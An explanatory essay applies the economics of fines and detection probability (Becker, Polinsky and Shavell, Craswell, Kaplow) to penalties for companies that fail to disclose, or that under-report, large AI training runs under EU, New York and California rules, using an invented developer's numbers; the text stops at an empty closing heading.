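# Setting penalties for violations that regulators rarely detect, with application to undisclosed AI training runs

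## What makes a rarely detected violation hard to deter?

States employ inspectors, tax auditors, police officers and prosecutors to find and penalise people who break the law. The standard economic theory of this public enforcement assumes that a person or firm weighs the gain from a violation against the expected penalty. Montesquieu, Beccaria and especially Jeremy Bentham wrote on the subject in the eighteenth century; Gary Becker gave the theory a mathematical form in 1968, and several hundred articles have followed. The expected penalty is close to the fine when violations are easy to see, but only a small fraction of it when regulators find few of them. Regulators must then raise the fine, detect more violations or use some other sanction. A recent example is the training of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some laws require companies to tell a public authority about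 such a model, and the authority may never learn of it if they don't.

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) begin with the simplest case, in which the state catches every violator. An act gives the violator a gain and harms others. The gain can be income or savings, such as the money a factory saves by not buying pollution controls. Since the fine is certain, the violator acts if and only if the gain exceeds the fine.

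Now let the state catch only some violators. The firm compares its gain, G, with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the detection probability, p: the chance that the regulator finds a given violation, proves it and penalises the firm for it. The firm violates the rule if

G > p × fine.

With p at 5 per cent, a fine of $100 million costs the firm $5 million on average. A newspaper will report the $100 million, but a firm deciding whether to break the rule has reason to budget for the $5 million. (This supposes a firm that cares only about averages. One that dreads a large loss will give the fine more weight, and one whose managers expect to leave before any audit will give it less.)

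### The links of detection

At least four things have to happen before a violator pays a penalty. An inspector has to audit the firm, and the audit has to find the violation, which the firm may have deliberately hidden. The regulator then has to prove its case, on evidence that the firm's lawyers will dispute, and collect the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state bears the costs of identifying and seizing assets when a violator resists payment, and that no fine can take more than the violator owns.

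Suppose, purely for illustration, that the regulator audits one firm in four while the evidence still exists. An audit of a guilty firm finds the violation half the time, the regulator proves half of the violations it finds, and the firm ends up paying in four proven cases out of five. Then

p = 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.05.

The chance is 12.5 per cent after the second link, 6.25 per cent after the third and 5 per cent at the end. None of the four links has a very low probability on its own, yet nineteen violators in twenty pay nothing. Because the probabilities multiply, improving one link has a limited effect. If this regulator audited every firm and changed nothing else, p would rise only to 20 per cent, because its auditors would still miss half of the violations and its lawyers would still lose half of the remaining cases.

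The probabilities of the early links depend a good deal on whether anyone outside the firm has noticed the violation. Polinsky and Shavell use this point to explain why some law enforcement is public. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it and can sue, so the state can leave most of the investigation to the victim. When victims cannot easily tell who injured them, the state has to find the violator. Failure to file a report is an extreme case because it leaves no victim to complain. Unless someone inside the firm talks, the regulator has to discover the violation itself, and p depends on the money and staff the state gives it to find violators and prove its cases.

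### Prices and prohibitions

The amount of deterrence a regulator should want depends on the kind of rule. Polinsky and Shavell consider a factory that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a disposal site. If the state fines every discharge an amount equal to the harm, H, the factory will pollute only when hauling would cost more than H, and society is then better off if it pollutes. The fine works as a price for polluting, and the regulator can set it by knowing H, without knowing how much the factory gains.

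Other rules are meant to be obeyed every time. Polinsky and Shavell note that some economists doubt that the gains from every harmful act should count towards social welfare. Where the gains do not count, society would want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence, which is a reason for both a higher sanction and a higher probability of detection.

A duty to report belongs with these rules, though for a slightly different reason. Filing a notice takes little effort, and most of what a firm gains by silence comes from avoiding what the notice would trigger, such as safety tests, security requirements or awkward questions. Avoiding worthwhile requirements is not a benefit to weigh against the harm, and requirements that aren't worthwhile should be changed for everyone. Disclosure can do real harm by exposing trade secrets to rivals, but lawmakers can deal with that directly. Article 52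 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to respect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models that pose systemic risk. It also allows a developer to argue in its notification that its model, as an exception, poses no such risk. It is hard to construct a case in which silence is efficient. The expected penalty therefore has to exceed the gain of every firm under the duty, including the firm that gains most from silence, and the regulator has to estimate G to set it.

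H is harder to estimate here. Failing to file a notice does almost no measurable harm in itself. It matters because it removes an occasion for someone outside the firm to look at the model, which lowers p for every other rule that applies to it. No harm follows if the hidden model is safe, but the loss may be enormous if it is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell treat H as expected harm in uncertain cases, which is right in principle but not much help in practice. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the State Senate's amending bill, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose that hiding a model adds one chance in 10,000 of a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is then $100,000, but at one chance in a hundred it is $10 million. There are no past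 cases to show which estimate is closer, whereas the firm's own budget gives at least some evidence of the gain from hiding.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Legislators who want to single out the most powerful AI models need a test they can apply early, and most have chosen training compute. To train a model, a developer runs data through it on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and the speed of the chips to the car's speed. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. The two most important thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26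 operations. The higher is roughly five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its flagship 2023 model.

Training compute has practical advantages as a basis for regulatory thresholds. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that it tracks capability and that developers can estimate it before training starts. It also tracks cost, so a compute threshold exempts small laboratories. Most relevant to enforcement, outsiders can in principle check it. A company that rents out computing power could confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets.

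Training compute is a rough measure of danger, and it is getting rougher. The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. It also says that many refinements made after pre-training, the main training phase, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. Erben and colleagues likewise find that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers have moved effort out of pre-training. They would keep the compute threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and compute seems adequate for that modest purpose.

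For enforcement, how training compute is defined matters as much as where the threshold is set. When the law-journal article appeared, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and the usual estimates counted only the final pre-training run. The EU and New York also count other compute, including later fine-tuning. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations in pre-training and 0.2 × 10^26 afterwards, its total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over New York's threshold, but the usual estimate would count only the pre-training and put it under. Developers can break a disclosure rule either by not disclosing a run above the threshold (an undeclared run) or by declaring the run but stating less compute than it used (under-reporting). Under-reporting at least gives the regulator a figure to check, though a dispute over what counts can make the violation hard to prove. With an undeclared run,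 the regulator has no document to start from.

### Who has to disclose what

The European Union currently requires the most. Article 51 of the AI Act, in the Commission's text, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model meets that condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty to notify can therefore arise during training or even before it. PPC Land, in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, reported that the Commission's guidelines extend notification to the planning phase because developers allocate computing resources for large runs in advance. Erben and colleagues had proposed notification at about the same point,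 when the developer commits resources to pre-training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider's wider obligations also begin when pre-training starts.

Strictly speaking, Article 52 applies to models, but its timing makes it a duty to report large training runs. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models a company never releases, so keeping a model in-house is not a safe way to avoid this duty. The Commission may designate a model that nobody notified as one with systemic risk on its own initiative, but only if it learns of the model.

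The number of firms under this duty is growing. In spring 2026, the Commission said on its guidance page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that the 10^25 threshold was under review. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The consolidated text of July 2026 still uses 10^25.

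The United States briefly had a federal duty aimed more directly at training. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to the law-journal article, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 to carry out the order. The rule would have required developers to report "any ongoing or planned activities" in training such models, along with their safety measures and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when the rule was still a proposal, and no federal duty to report a training run has replaced it.

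California, New York and Illinois instead require developers to publish information or register. These duties are far from a requirement to report a training run. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that uses more than 10^26 operations, but starting the run does not require it to file anything about the run. Its transparency report is due when it deploys the model, meaning when it makes the model available to third parties for purposes other than development or testing. The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute.

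Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also have a disclosure statement on file before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The National Law Review reports that the state has already opened its registration portal and wants these companies registered by 1 January. The statement identifies the company and its offices, owners and contacts, so a registered developer can begin any number of runs without another filing about them. A partial exception is the summary, normally quarterly, of any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This summary might reveal an unreleased model, but the Act does not require a list of runs. The Act allows the supervising office to consider further reporting requirements, so New York could require such a list by regulation.

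Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that California's law, SB 53, requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as New York's, so California's report is also tied to deployment. Of the duties described here, only the lapsed federal one and the EU's apply to the training run itself. A developer that trains a very large model without releasing it may violate Article 52, but the New York and California transparency rules require no report until it deploys the model.

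### An invented developer

The rest of the arithmetic uses a single example with made-up numbers. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion is about to train a model above the threshold for mandatory disclosure. Hiding the run would gain it $40 million, because it would skip safety work and finish earlier. The detection probability is 5 per cent, which is the product of the four links above and not an estimate of any real regulator's record. The developer can pay any fine, keeps the $40 million even if it is caught, and faces no other consequence. H has no assigned value because there is no good way to choose one.

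The gain is only 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, but a fine of $500 million would still not deter the violation. The expected fine is $25 million, so the developer comes out $15 million ahead, on average, by not reporting. If p were 10 per cent, the expected fine would be $50 million, and the developer would do better to report.

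## How large must a fine be when few violations are caught?

A fine of $500 million does not deter the hypothetical developer. How much larger the fine must be depends on whether it is meant to put a price on the violation or to enforce a ban. The two aims lead to different formulas, and for a hidden training run the resulting fines can differ by billions of dollars.

### Becker's model and the multiplier principle

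Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than using the same time and resources in some other way. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence (including any satisfaction that isn't money), F the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction and U the utility the offender gets from a given income. The expected utility of the offence is

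p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Raising either the probability of being caught (p) or the fine (F) lowers the expected utility of offending, so fewer people offend. For an offender who cares only about the average outcome, a given percentage increase in p deters as much as the same percentage increase in F. People with experience of the courts generally thought the probability mattered more. Becker showed that, in his model, this would be true only of offenders who like risk.

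He then asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". He added up the harm from offences (less what offenders gain), the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them, and looked for the p and F that make the total smallest. Fines add little to this total because, apart from the cost of collecting them, they only move money from the offender to the public, whereas a prison term is a loss to the prisoner and an expense to everyone else.

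If p is fixed and the only punishment is a fine, the best fine follows in a few lines, which Polinsky and Shavell set out. Firms violate the rule when G > pF. Let z(G) describe how common each level of gain is among firms. The net benefit to society is then

W = ∫ (G − H) z(G) dG, taken over all G above pF,

and its derivative with respect to the fine is p(H − pF) z(pF). If pF is below H, the derivative is positive. Firms with gains between pF and H are breaking the rule and doing more harm than they gain, and a higher fine would stop them. If pF is above H, the fine is holding back firms whose gains exceed the harm. The best fine lies where pF = H, so

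F = H/p.

Under the multiplier principle, the regulator sets the fine by multiplying the harm by 1/p, where p is the share of violations it penalises. The multiplier is 4 when it penalises a quarter of violations and 20 when it penalises 5 per cent. Polinsky and Shavell credit Bentham and Becker with the formula, and Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds an early version in Beccaria.

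### Fines based on the gain

The derivation counts the violator's gain as a benefit to society. For some conduct that makes no sense. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, writes of acts that are "definitely undesirable", with tax evasion as an example, and a failure to report a training run belongs in the same class for the reasons given earlier. If G now stands for the largest gain of any firm under the duty, pF has to exceed G, which means

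F > G/p,

For the invented developer this is $40 million divided by 0.05, so the fine has to be more than $800 million.

A fine of G/p doesn't depend on the harm, H, but it often produces the same behaviour as a fine of H/p. Whenever the harm exceeds every firm's gain, both fines deter every firm. G/p is the smallest fine that does so, which can make it much more practical. If hiding the run caused an expected harm of $1 billion, the fine under the multiplier principle would be $20 billion, the developer's entire yearly revenue, but any fine over $800 million would be enough.

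Confusing the rules does the most damage when H is smaller than G, or when the regulator thinks it is. Suppose the regulator estimates the expected harm at $10 million and applies the multiplier principle. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine is $200 million and the developer expects to pay $10 million. Hiding the run gains the developer $40 million, so it hides the run and expects to come out $30 million ahead.

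The opposite mistake is to apply G/p to conduct that is sometimes worthwhile. Suppose a factory's waste would do $1 million of harm if discharged and would cost $3 million to haul away, and the regulator catches one discharge in ten. Under H/p, the fine is $10 million. The factory discharges the waste, expects to pay $1 million in fines, and saves $3 million in hauling, which is $2 million more than the harm it does. A fine large enough to remove the gain would have to exceed $30 million, and the factory would then spend $3 million to prevent $1 million of harm.

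A harm-based fine can be too high or too low, whereas a gain-based fine only has to be high enough, as long as firms that comply are sure of paying nothing. Craswell borrows a distinction from the law-and-economics scholar Robert Cooter between "prices", which charge for harm and have to be accurate, and "sanctions", which can be as large as the legislator likes provided that courts never impose them by mistake on someone who behaved well. A compute threshold is a clearer line than most legal standards, but a developer whose count comes out near 10^25 can't be certain which side a regulator would put it on. If the fine were enormous, the developer might notify unnecessarily, which is a small burden, or stop training early to stay clear of the line, which could be a large loss.

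### Forfeiture and delay

The $800 million assumes that the developer keeps its $40 million even if the regulator penalises it. Many legal systems can order disgorgement, which means giving up the profit made from the violation. The developer would then keep G only when it escapes, so violating is worth (1 − p)G − pF on average, and the fine deters if

F > G(1 − p)/p.

If the developer also forfeits its $40 million gain, the fine needed to deter it falls to $40 million × 0.95/0.05, or $760 million. The total penalty if it is caught must still exceed $800 million. Forfeiture lowers the necessary fine by the amount of the gain, whatever the chance of detection. That is half of the fine needed without forfeiture when the regulator catches half of violators, but only 5 per cent of it here. Forfeiture alone would hardly deter the developer, which would still come out $38 million ahead on average.

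Punishment is also delayed. Suppose the developer pays the fine three years after it receives the gain, and can earn 10 per cent a year on its money in the meantime. At the time it decides whether to commit the violation, each dollar of the fine costs it 1/1.1³ dollars, or about 75 cents. The fine has to rise by a third to make up for this, from $800 million to about $1.065 billion. The delay has the same effect as a fall in p from 5 to about 3.8 per cent. If the developer must also forfeit the gain, the fine has to exceed about $1.012 billion with 10 per cent interest on the forfeited gain, and about $1.025 billion without interest. Charging the same interest on the fine as well, from the date of the violation, would cancel the effect of the delay.

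The fine must exceed these amounts, for a gain of $40 million:

| Detection probability | Fine alone | Fine on top of forfeiture | Fine alone, paid after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | $40 million | $106 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $160 million | $266 million |
| 10% | $400 million | $360 million | $532 million |
| 5% | $800 million | $760 million | $1,065 million |
| 1% | $4,000 million | $3,960 million | $5,324 million |

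Forfeiture and delay affect the required fine, but much less than p, the probability of detection, does. Raising p from 5 to 10 per cent lowers the required fine by $400 million, ten times the reduction from forfeiture.

### The regulator's own costs

Violations cost the public something beyond the harm, because somebody has to investigate and prosecute. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, work out which of these costs belong in the fine. Fixed costs, such as testing the water in a lake, are the same however many polluters there are. Variable costs, such as prosecuting and penalising a polluter, rise with the number of offenders. One more violation therefore does harm H and, with probability p, causes a further expense k for imposing the fine. If the firm is to face both, pF must equal H + pk, so

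F = H/p + k.

In their example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the state catches half of all polluters, and imposing a fine costs $3,000. The best fine is $23,000. A polluter then expects to pay $11,500, which covers the harm and the expected $1,500 cost of imposing the fine. The fine leaves out the cost of testing the lake, which the state has already paid and which one more polluter doesn't increase. Including it would deter some pollution whose benefits exceed the harm and the added enforcement cost. Fixed costs still affect the fine indirectly, because they influence what share of polluters the state chooses to catch.

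The state spends k only on violators who pay the fine, so k is not divided by p. But the state also spends money investigating and prosecuting cases that it goes on to lose. Polinsky and Shavell's general principle is to divide each cost by the probability, when the cost is incurred, that the violator will end up paying. If each investigation and prosecution costs s, and a violation that the regulator has found leads to payment with probability q, the fine becomes H/p + s/q + k.

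The links in the earlier example give q = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and p = 0.05. Suppose the harm is $10 million, each case costs $2 million to pursue, and collecting a fine costs $500,000. The fine is then $10 million / 0.05 = $200 million for the harm, plus $2 million / 0.4 = $5 million for pursuing the case and $500,000 for collection. When detection is this rare, enforcement costs barely change the size of a harm-based fine. They don't appear in the gain-based rule, because the fine only has to outweigh G and a deterred firm never needs to be prosecuted.

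Polinsky and Shavell note that firms fight harder against larger fines, for instance by concealing assets, and that the best fine is somewhat lower where this makes enforcement more expensive. They add that firms may also hide their violations better, so that the probability of detection, p, falls as the fine, F, rises. A larger fine then deters more only if p falls by a smaller percentage than F rises.

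### When careful firms are caught less often

So far p has been a fixed number, but Craswell thinks it usually depends on how the firm behaves. He argues that the multiplier principle is "almost never necessary" for the right amount of deterrence, although it is sufficient if a court recalculates the multiplier for every defendant.

His example is a firm with a 1 per cent chance of leaking toxic waste. A leak would do $6 million of damage, or $5 million if the firm first altered its operations. The alteration therefore reduces expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, and is worth making if it costs less than $10,000. If the firm has to pay for only a quarter of its leaks, the alteration reduces its expected liability from $15,000 to $12,500. That saves the firm only $2,500, so it has too little reason to make the alteration. Multiplying damages by four restores the saving to $10,000, as the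 principle predicts.

Now suppose that courts and prosecutors go easier on careful firms, so the alteration also cuts the probability of paying from 25 to 10 per cent. With no multiplier, expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000. The firm saves $10,000, which is the right incentive, even though it never expects to pay more than a quarter of the harm it does. Deterrence depends on how much more the firm expects to pay if it behaves badly than if it behaves well, and here most of that difference comes from the drop in the probability of paying.

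A multiplier of four for everybody would now make the alteration worth $40,000 to the firm, four times its value to society. This is surprising, because four is the correct multiplier for careless firms and too low for careful ones. A court that recalculated case by case would avoid the problem by assigning careful firms a multiplier of ten. After a leak, the careless firm would pay $24 million and the careful one $50 million, which makes their expected liabilities $60,000 and $50,000. Craswell describes the rising multiplier as a tax on improvement, and it cancels the reward that a lower p would otherwise bring. A constant multiplier imposes no such tax and usually has to be smaller.

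How much smaller depends on how fast p falls. The best constant multiplier is the reduction in expected harm divided by the reduction in expected liability before the multiplier is applied. For small changes in precautions, Craswell writes this as H′/(H′p + Hp′), where the primes mark rates of change and all values are taken at the socially best level of care. A constant fine, which is the same sum for every violator, should equal the reduction in expected harm divided by the reduction in the overall chance of paying. Craswell calculates the multipliers below and the $20 million fine, and the other fines follow from the same arithmetic.

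| Probability of paying after a leak, if the firm takes the precaution (25% if not) | Case-by-case multipliers (careless, careful) | Best constant multiplier | Best constant fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4, 4 | 4 | No fine works |
| 20% | 4, 5 | 2 | $20 million |
| 10% | 4, 10 | 1 | $6.7 million |
| 5% | 4, 20 | 0.8 | $5 million |

In the bottom row, the best fine is less than the damage the firm caused, even though firms usually escape paying anything. In the top row, a constant fine achieves nothing, because taking the precaution changes neither the firm's chance of being fined nor the amount it would pay.

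Legislators can also reach the same result by adding a fixed sum to each damages award, subtracting one, or moving the legal standard. If the best level of risk is 1 per cent and firms are choosing 1.5 per cent, a limit of 0.75 per cent makes their existing conduct a more obvious violation and so raises the chance of a penalty. Even a ceiling on damages can be sensible when the aim is a lower constant multiplier, though it is plainly harmful if the aim is to charge each firm H/p.

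Whether p falls as a firm takes more care depends on the stage of enforcement. Care may not affect the chance of detection, since a police officer is either beside the road or not, however fast the driver is going. But the officer is more likely to stop someone thirty miles an hour over the limit than someone five over. Craswell expects most of the variation to come after detection, when prosecutors choose the worst cases and courts give careful defendants the benefit of the doubt. Damages can also fall with care. If a court would attribute $5 million of damage to the careless firm in his example but only $1 million to the careful one, the firm again saves $10,000 by taking the precaution, even though p is 25 per cent in both cases.

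Craswell does not conclude that regulators should abandon H/p. It requires estimating only the harm and the probability, whereas the alternatives require knowing how both would have changed had the firm behaved slightly better. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm regardless of how careful it was, H/p also gives the firm a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. The alternatives also have practical advantages. A legislature can set a constant fine once, after commissioning studies, and adjust it later. Smaller penalties are less likely to exceed what a firm can pay, and they leave less to fight about in court. Under H/p, a defendant that did $5 million of harm saves $5 million by persuading a judge that p was 25 rather than 20 per cent, as much as it would save by winning outright in a system with no multiplier. The public may also find it hard to accept a rule under which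 the careful firm pays $50 million and the careless one $24 million. Craswell found hardly any examples of true case-by-case multipliers in law.

His argument helps a regulator of training runs less than it seems to. It applies to conduct that comes in degrees, and he deliberately sets aside rules under which a firm that complies is sure to pay nothing. A duty to notify is close to such a rule, because a developer that files the notice cuts its chance of a penalty to about zero, while one that keeps quiet faces the full probability p. The fine therefore still has to exceed G/p.

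Under-reporting comes in degrees, and the probability of detection, p, may be lower for more serious violations. Suppose the regulator would catch 10 per cent of developers that understate their compute, since it has a figure to check, but only 5 per cent of those that declare nothing. The fine is $600 million for either violation, and either would gain the developer $40 million. The expected penalty for understating is $60 million, which is enough to deter the developer, but the expected penalty for hiding the run altogether is only $30 million, which is not. Craswell notes in a footnote that those who commit serious offences may take greater pains to conceal them. Here, the fine for an undeclared run would have to be twice the fine for understating compute just to make the expected penalties equal.

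### The probability that firms believe in

All these formulas divide by p, or by something that depends on it, and nobody observes p directly, because a regulator knows how many violations it has penalised but not how many it has missed. Craswell suggests that rough estimates may be good enough for the multiplier principle, provided that the resulting penalties are right on average. But estimates of p that are right on average produce fines that are too high on average. If the true p is 5 per cent and the regulator estimates it at 2.5 per cent half the time and 7.5 per cent the other half, the fines for a harm of $10 million are $400 million and $133 million. The average fine is $267 million, when the right one is $200 million.

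The gain-based rule fails differently. With the same two estimates, the regulator would set the developer's fine at either $1.6 billion or $533 million. The first is well above what is needed to deter the violation, but the second leaves an expected fine of about $27 million, which is less than the $40 million gain. A regulator whose estimates are right on average would thus fail to deter the violation half the time. Since a clear duty to report makes setting the fine too high fairly harmless, the regulator should use the lowest p it considers plausible.

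Even a perfect estimate of p would not be enough to set the right fine, because firms act on their own estimates. Craswell notes this in another footnote and then assumes that the firm's belief is correct. If the invented developer thinks its chance of a penalty is 2 per cent, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter it. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, any fine above $400 million is enough, however rarely the regulator actually catches violators.

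Underestimating the probability of detection, p, weakens deterrence more when p is low. Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by hiding a run, the regulator sets the fine 10 per cent above the minimum needed to deter it, and the developer underestimates p by one percentage point. If p is 50 per cent, the fine is $88 million, and the developer complies because it expects to pay $43 million on average. If p is 5 per cent, the fine is $880 million, but the developer expects to pay only about $35 million on average, so it hides the run. The same error lowers the expected fine by ten times as much in the second case because the fine is ten times as large. Bebchuk and Kaplow analysed imperfectly informed offenders in a 1992 article, which Polinsky and Shavell's survey lists among the works giving reasons to keep fines below the maximum.

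Firms also differ in how easy they really are to catch. Bebchuk and Kaplow's companion paper, *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, considers an authority that can observe these differences only after it has caught someone, or not at all, and finds that sanctions below the maximum may again be best. But if the aim is to deter every firm, a single fine has to be large enough to deter the one that is best at hiding. An $880 million fine would deter a developer with a 5 per cent chance of a penalty, but not one with the same gain whose more discreet staff lower that chance to 4 per cent.

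Firms' beliefs about p can also lag behind enforcement. A regulator that raised p from 5 to 10 per cent could in theory halve the developer's minimum fine to $400 million. But if it cut the fine before firms noticed the extra audits, a developer that still believed p was 5 per cent would expect to pay $20 million, and would hide the run.

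## Why not set very high fines and audit almost nobody?

The formulas so far have taken the detection probability, p, as given, but the state chooses it when it decides how many inspectors to employ. Employing inspectors costs much more than raising the fine, so Becker's model implies that the state should fine offenders everything they own and set p as low as a fine of that size allows.

### The argument for the maximal fine

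Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary entry that surveys the field, prove that the best fine is the maximum, which is the offender's entire wealth. If a fine is any lower, the state can raise it to the maximum and reduce p, the probability of detection, in proportion. The expected fine stays the same, so a firm that cares only about averages behaves as before, but the state needs fewer inspectors.

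The saving is large in the invented developer's case. Auditing one developer in four gives the regulator a p of 5 per cent, so the fine has to exceed $800 million. If the developer could pay a fine of $20 billion, p would have to be only slightly above 0.2 per cent, which the regulator can reach by auditing about one developer in a hundred. It could dismiss 24 of every 25 auditors without weakening deterrence. The fine would also ruin nobody, provided that developers worked out that the expected fine exceeded the gain and filed their notices. Kaplow considers the case with no limit on fines, in which the state could deter everyone at negligible cost with p close to zero.

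Polinsky and Shavell would go further and keep the probability of detection, p, so low that the expected fine is less than the harm even when the fine is set at its maximum. If the two were equal, people on the verge of offending would gain about as much as others lost, so letting them offend would do society almost no net harm and would save money on inspectors. This argument counts the offender's gain as a benefit, which makes little sense for a hidden training run. But Kaplow points out that even when nobody ought to commit an act, deterring the last few offenders often costs more than it is worth.

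Governments do not combine very high fines with very few audits. Kaplow notes that fines for most offences are far below what violators own. Economists have offered several reasons why this may be sensible, but some of them don't apply to a rich company.

### Offenders who dislike risk

A firm that cares only about its average loss would treat a 5 per cent chance of losing $800 million the same as a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $20 billion, but most people would not. If offenders dread large losses, the state can cut the probability of detection by a larger factor than it raises the fine and still deter the same people, but it then collects less in fines on average. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this lost revenue reflects the burden of bearing the greater risk, and that it can exceed what the state saves on enforcement.

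They first made the argument in 1979, about acts that some people ought to commit, such as breaking a contract that has become wasteful to perform. Kaplow extends it to acts that nobody should commit, since some people will usually offend anyway and bear the risk of being fined. In one of his examples, everybody has wealth of 12 and the act does harm of 1. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from it, and the tenth would gain 1. If nobody minds risk, the best policy is the maximal fine of about 12 with a p of 0.83 per cent, which deters the nine. If everybody dislikes risk, an expected fine of only 0.06 is enough to deter them, and the best policy is a fine of 9.84 with a p of 0.6 per cent, although offenders could pay about 11.9. The tenth person offends in both cases. Deterring him too would take a p of almost 4 per cent, which would cost 0.94, while the total harm if everyone offended would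 be only 1.

When enforcement is cheap enough in Kaplow's example, the maximal fine is optimal again. It is then worth deterring all ten people, and a fine that nobody pays exposes nobody to risk. This is a good reply to the concern about risk wherever the rule is clear, because a developer that files its notice takes no gamble, however large the fine. Kaplow doubts that risk explains how low real fines are. When the present fine is a small part of the offender's wealth, a slightly larger one adds almost no risk. Shareholders with stakes in many companies have even less reason to worry about that risk. An executive whose career depends on one company may worry a great deal, but that makes the company easier to deter.

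### Offenders who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what it legally owes, and treats this as a realistic possibility for firms as well as individuals. Any part of a fine that exceeds a firm's assets adds no deterrence. If a start-up with $100 million in assets would gain $40 million by hiding a run, the probability of detection, p, must exceed 40 per cent to deter it, however large the statutory fine. The regulator in the example reaches only 20 per cent even when it audits every firm.

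The start-up also affects how large a fine the regulator should set for the rich developer. If the regulator could raise p above 40 per cent for both, a $100 million fine would deter both, and threatening the rich developer with $20 billion would add nothing. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) finds more generally that the best fine is usually below the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be below the wealth of most.

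One remedy is to require firms to hold minimum assets or liability insurance before they take up a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that both requirements may shut out firms that have little money but would do more good than harm. The paper also finds that compulsory insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Otherwise it weakens their incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accident.

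Another remedy is to penalise the dangerous act without waiting for harm, which is how a duty to report training runs already works. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. Only some bad tanks leak, so the fine for using one can be much smaller than the fine for a spill. If a hidden model has a one in a hundred chance of causing a $1 billion loss, then before any multiplier, a fine imposed after the loss must cover $1 billion, while a fine for hiding the run needs to cover only $10 million.

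Even a rich company can limit how much it stands to lose by putting the risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. A fine that reaches only the subsidiary then deters no better than a fine on a start-up with equally few assets.

### When every violation carries the same fine

Maximal fines leave no room to punish worse violations more severely. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum penalty has no legal reason to spare the victim, and a factory fined the maximum for a small discharge might as well make a large one. George Stigler raised this problem in 1970. The remedy, which economists call marginal deterrence, is to punish more harmful acts more heavily, so that people who are going to offend anyway choose a less harmful act.

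Suppose the law caps the fine for any reporting violation at $500 million, and p is 5 per cent for all of them. The invented developer would gain $40 million by hiding its run completely and, say, $30 million by declaring it but understating its compute. If both violations carry the maximum fine, the expected fine is $25 million either way. The developer would hide the run, because that leaves it $15 million ahead, compared with $5 million for understating. If the fine for understating were $200 million, the expected fine would be $10 million, and the developer would choose that lesser violation because it would come out $20 million ahead.

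The drawback of the lower fine is that it deters fewer developers from understating runs. A second developer would gain $20 million by hiding a run and $12 million by understating it. It obeys the law if the fine for each violation is $500 million, but understates the run if the fine for understating is $200 million. Polinsky and Shavell describe this as a general conflict between steering offenders towards lesser violations and deterring violations altogether.

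They suggest that the state can also create marginal deterrence by making p higher for worse violations, for example by putting more police on kidnappings that end in murder. This is harder when the same inspection could reveal several kinds of violation. An audit of a company's computing records could reveal either an undeclared run or an understated one, so both violations have much the same chance of discovery. The regulator then has to distinguish between them through the size of the fine, and the best schedule is H/p for each violation, up to the maximum fine.

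None of this matters if the fine deters everyone. A $20 billion fine for both understating and hiding would stop both developers from doing either. But a developer that has hidden a run despite such a fine has nothing more to lose by destroying the records or lying to the auditors.

### Spending on concealment

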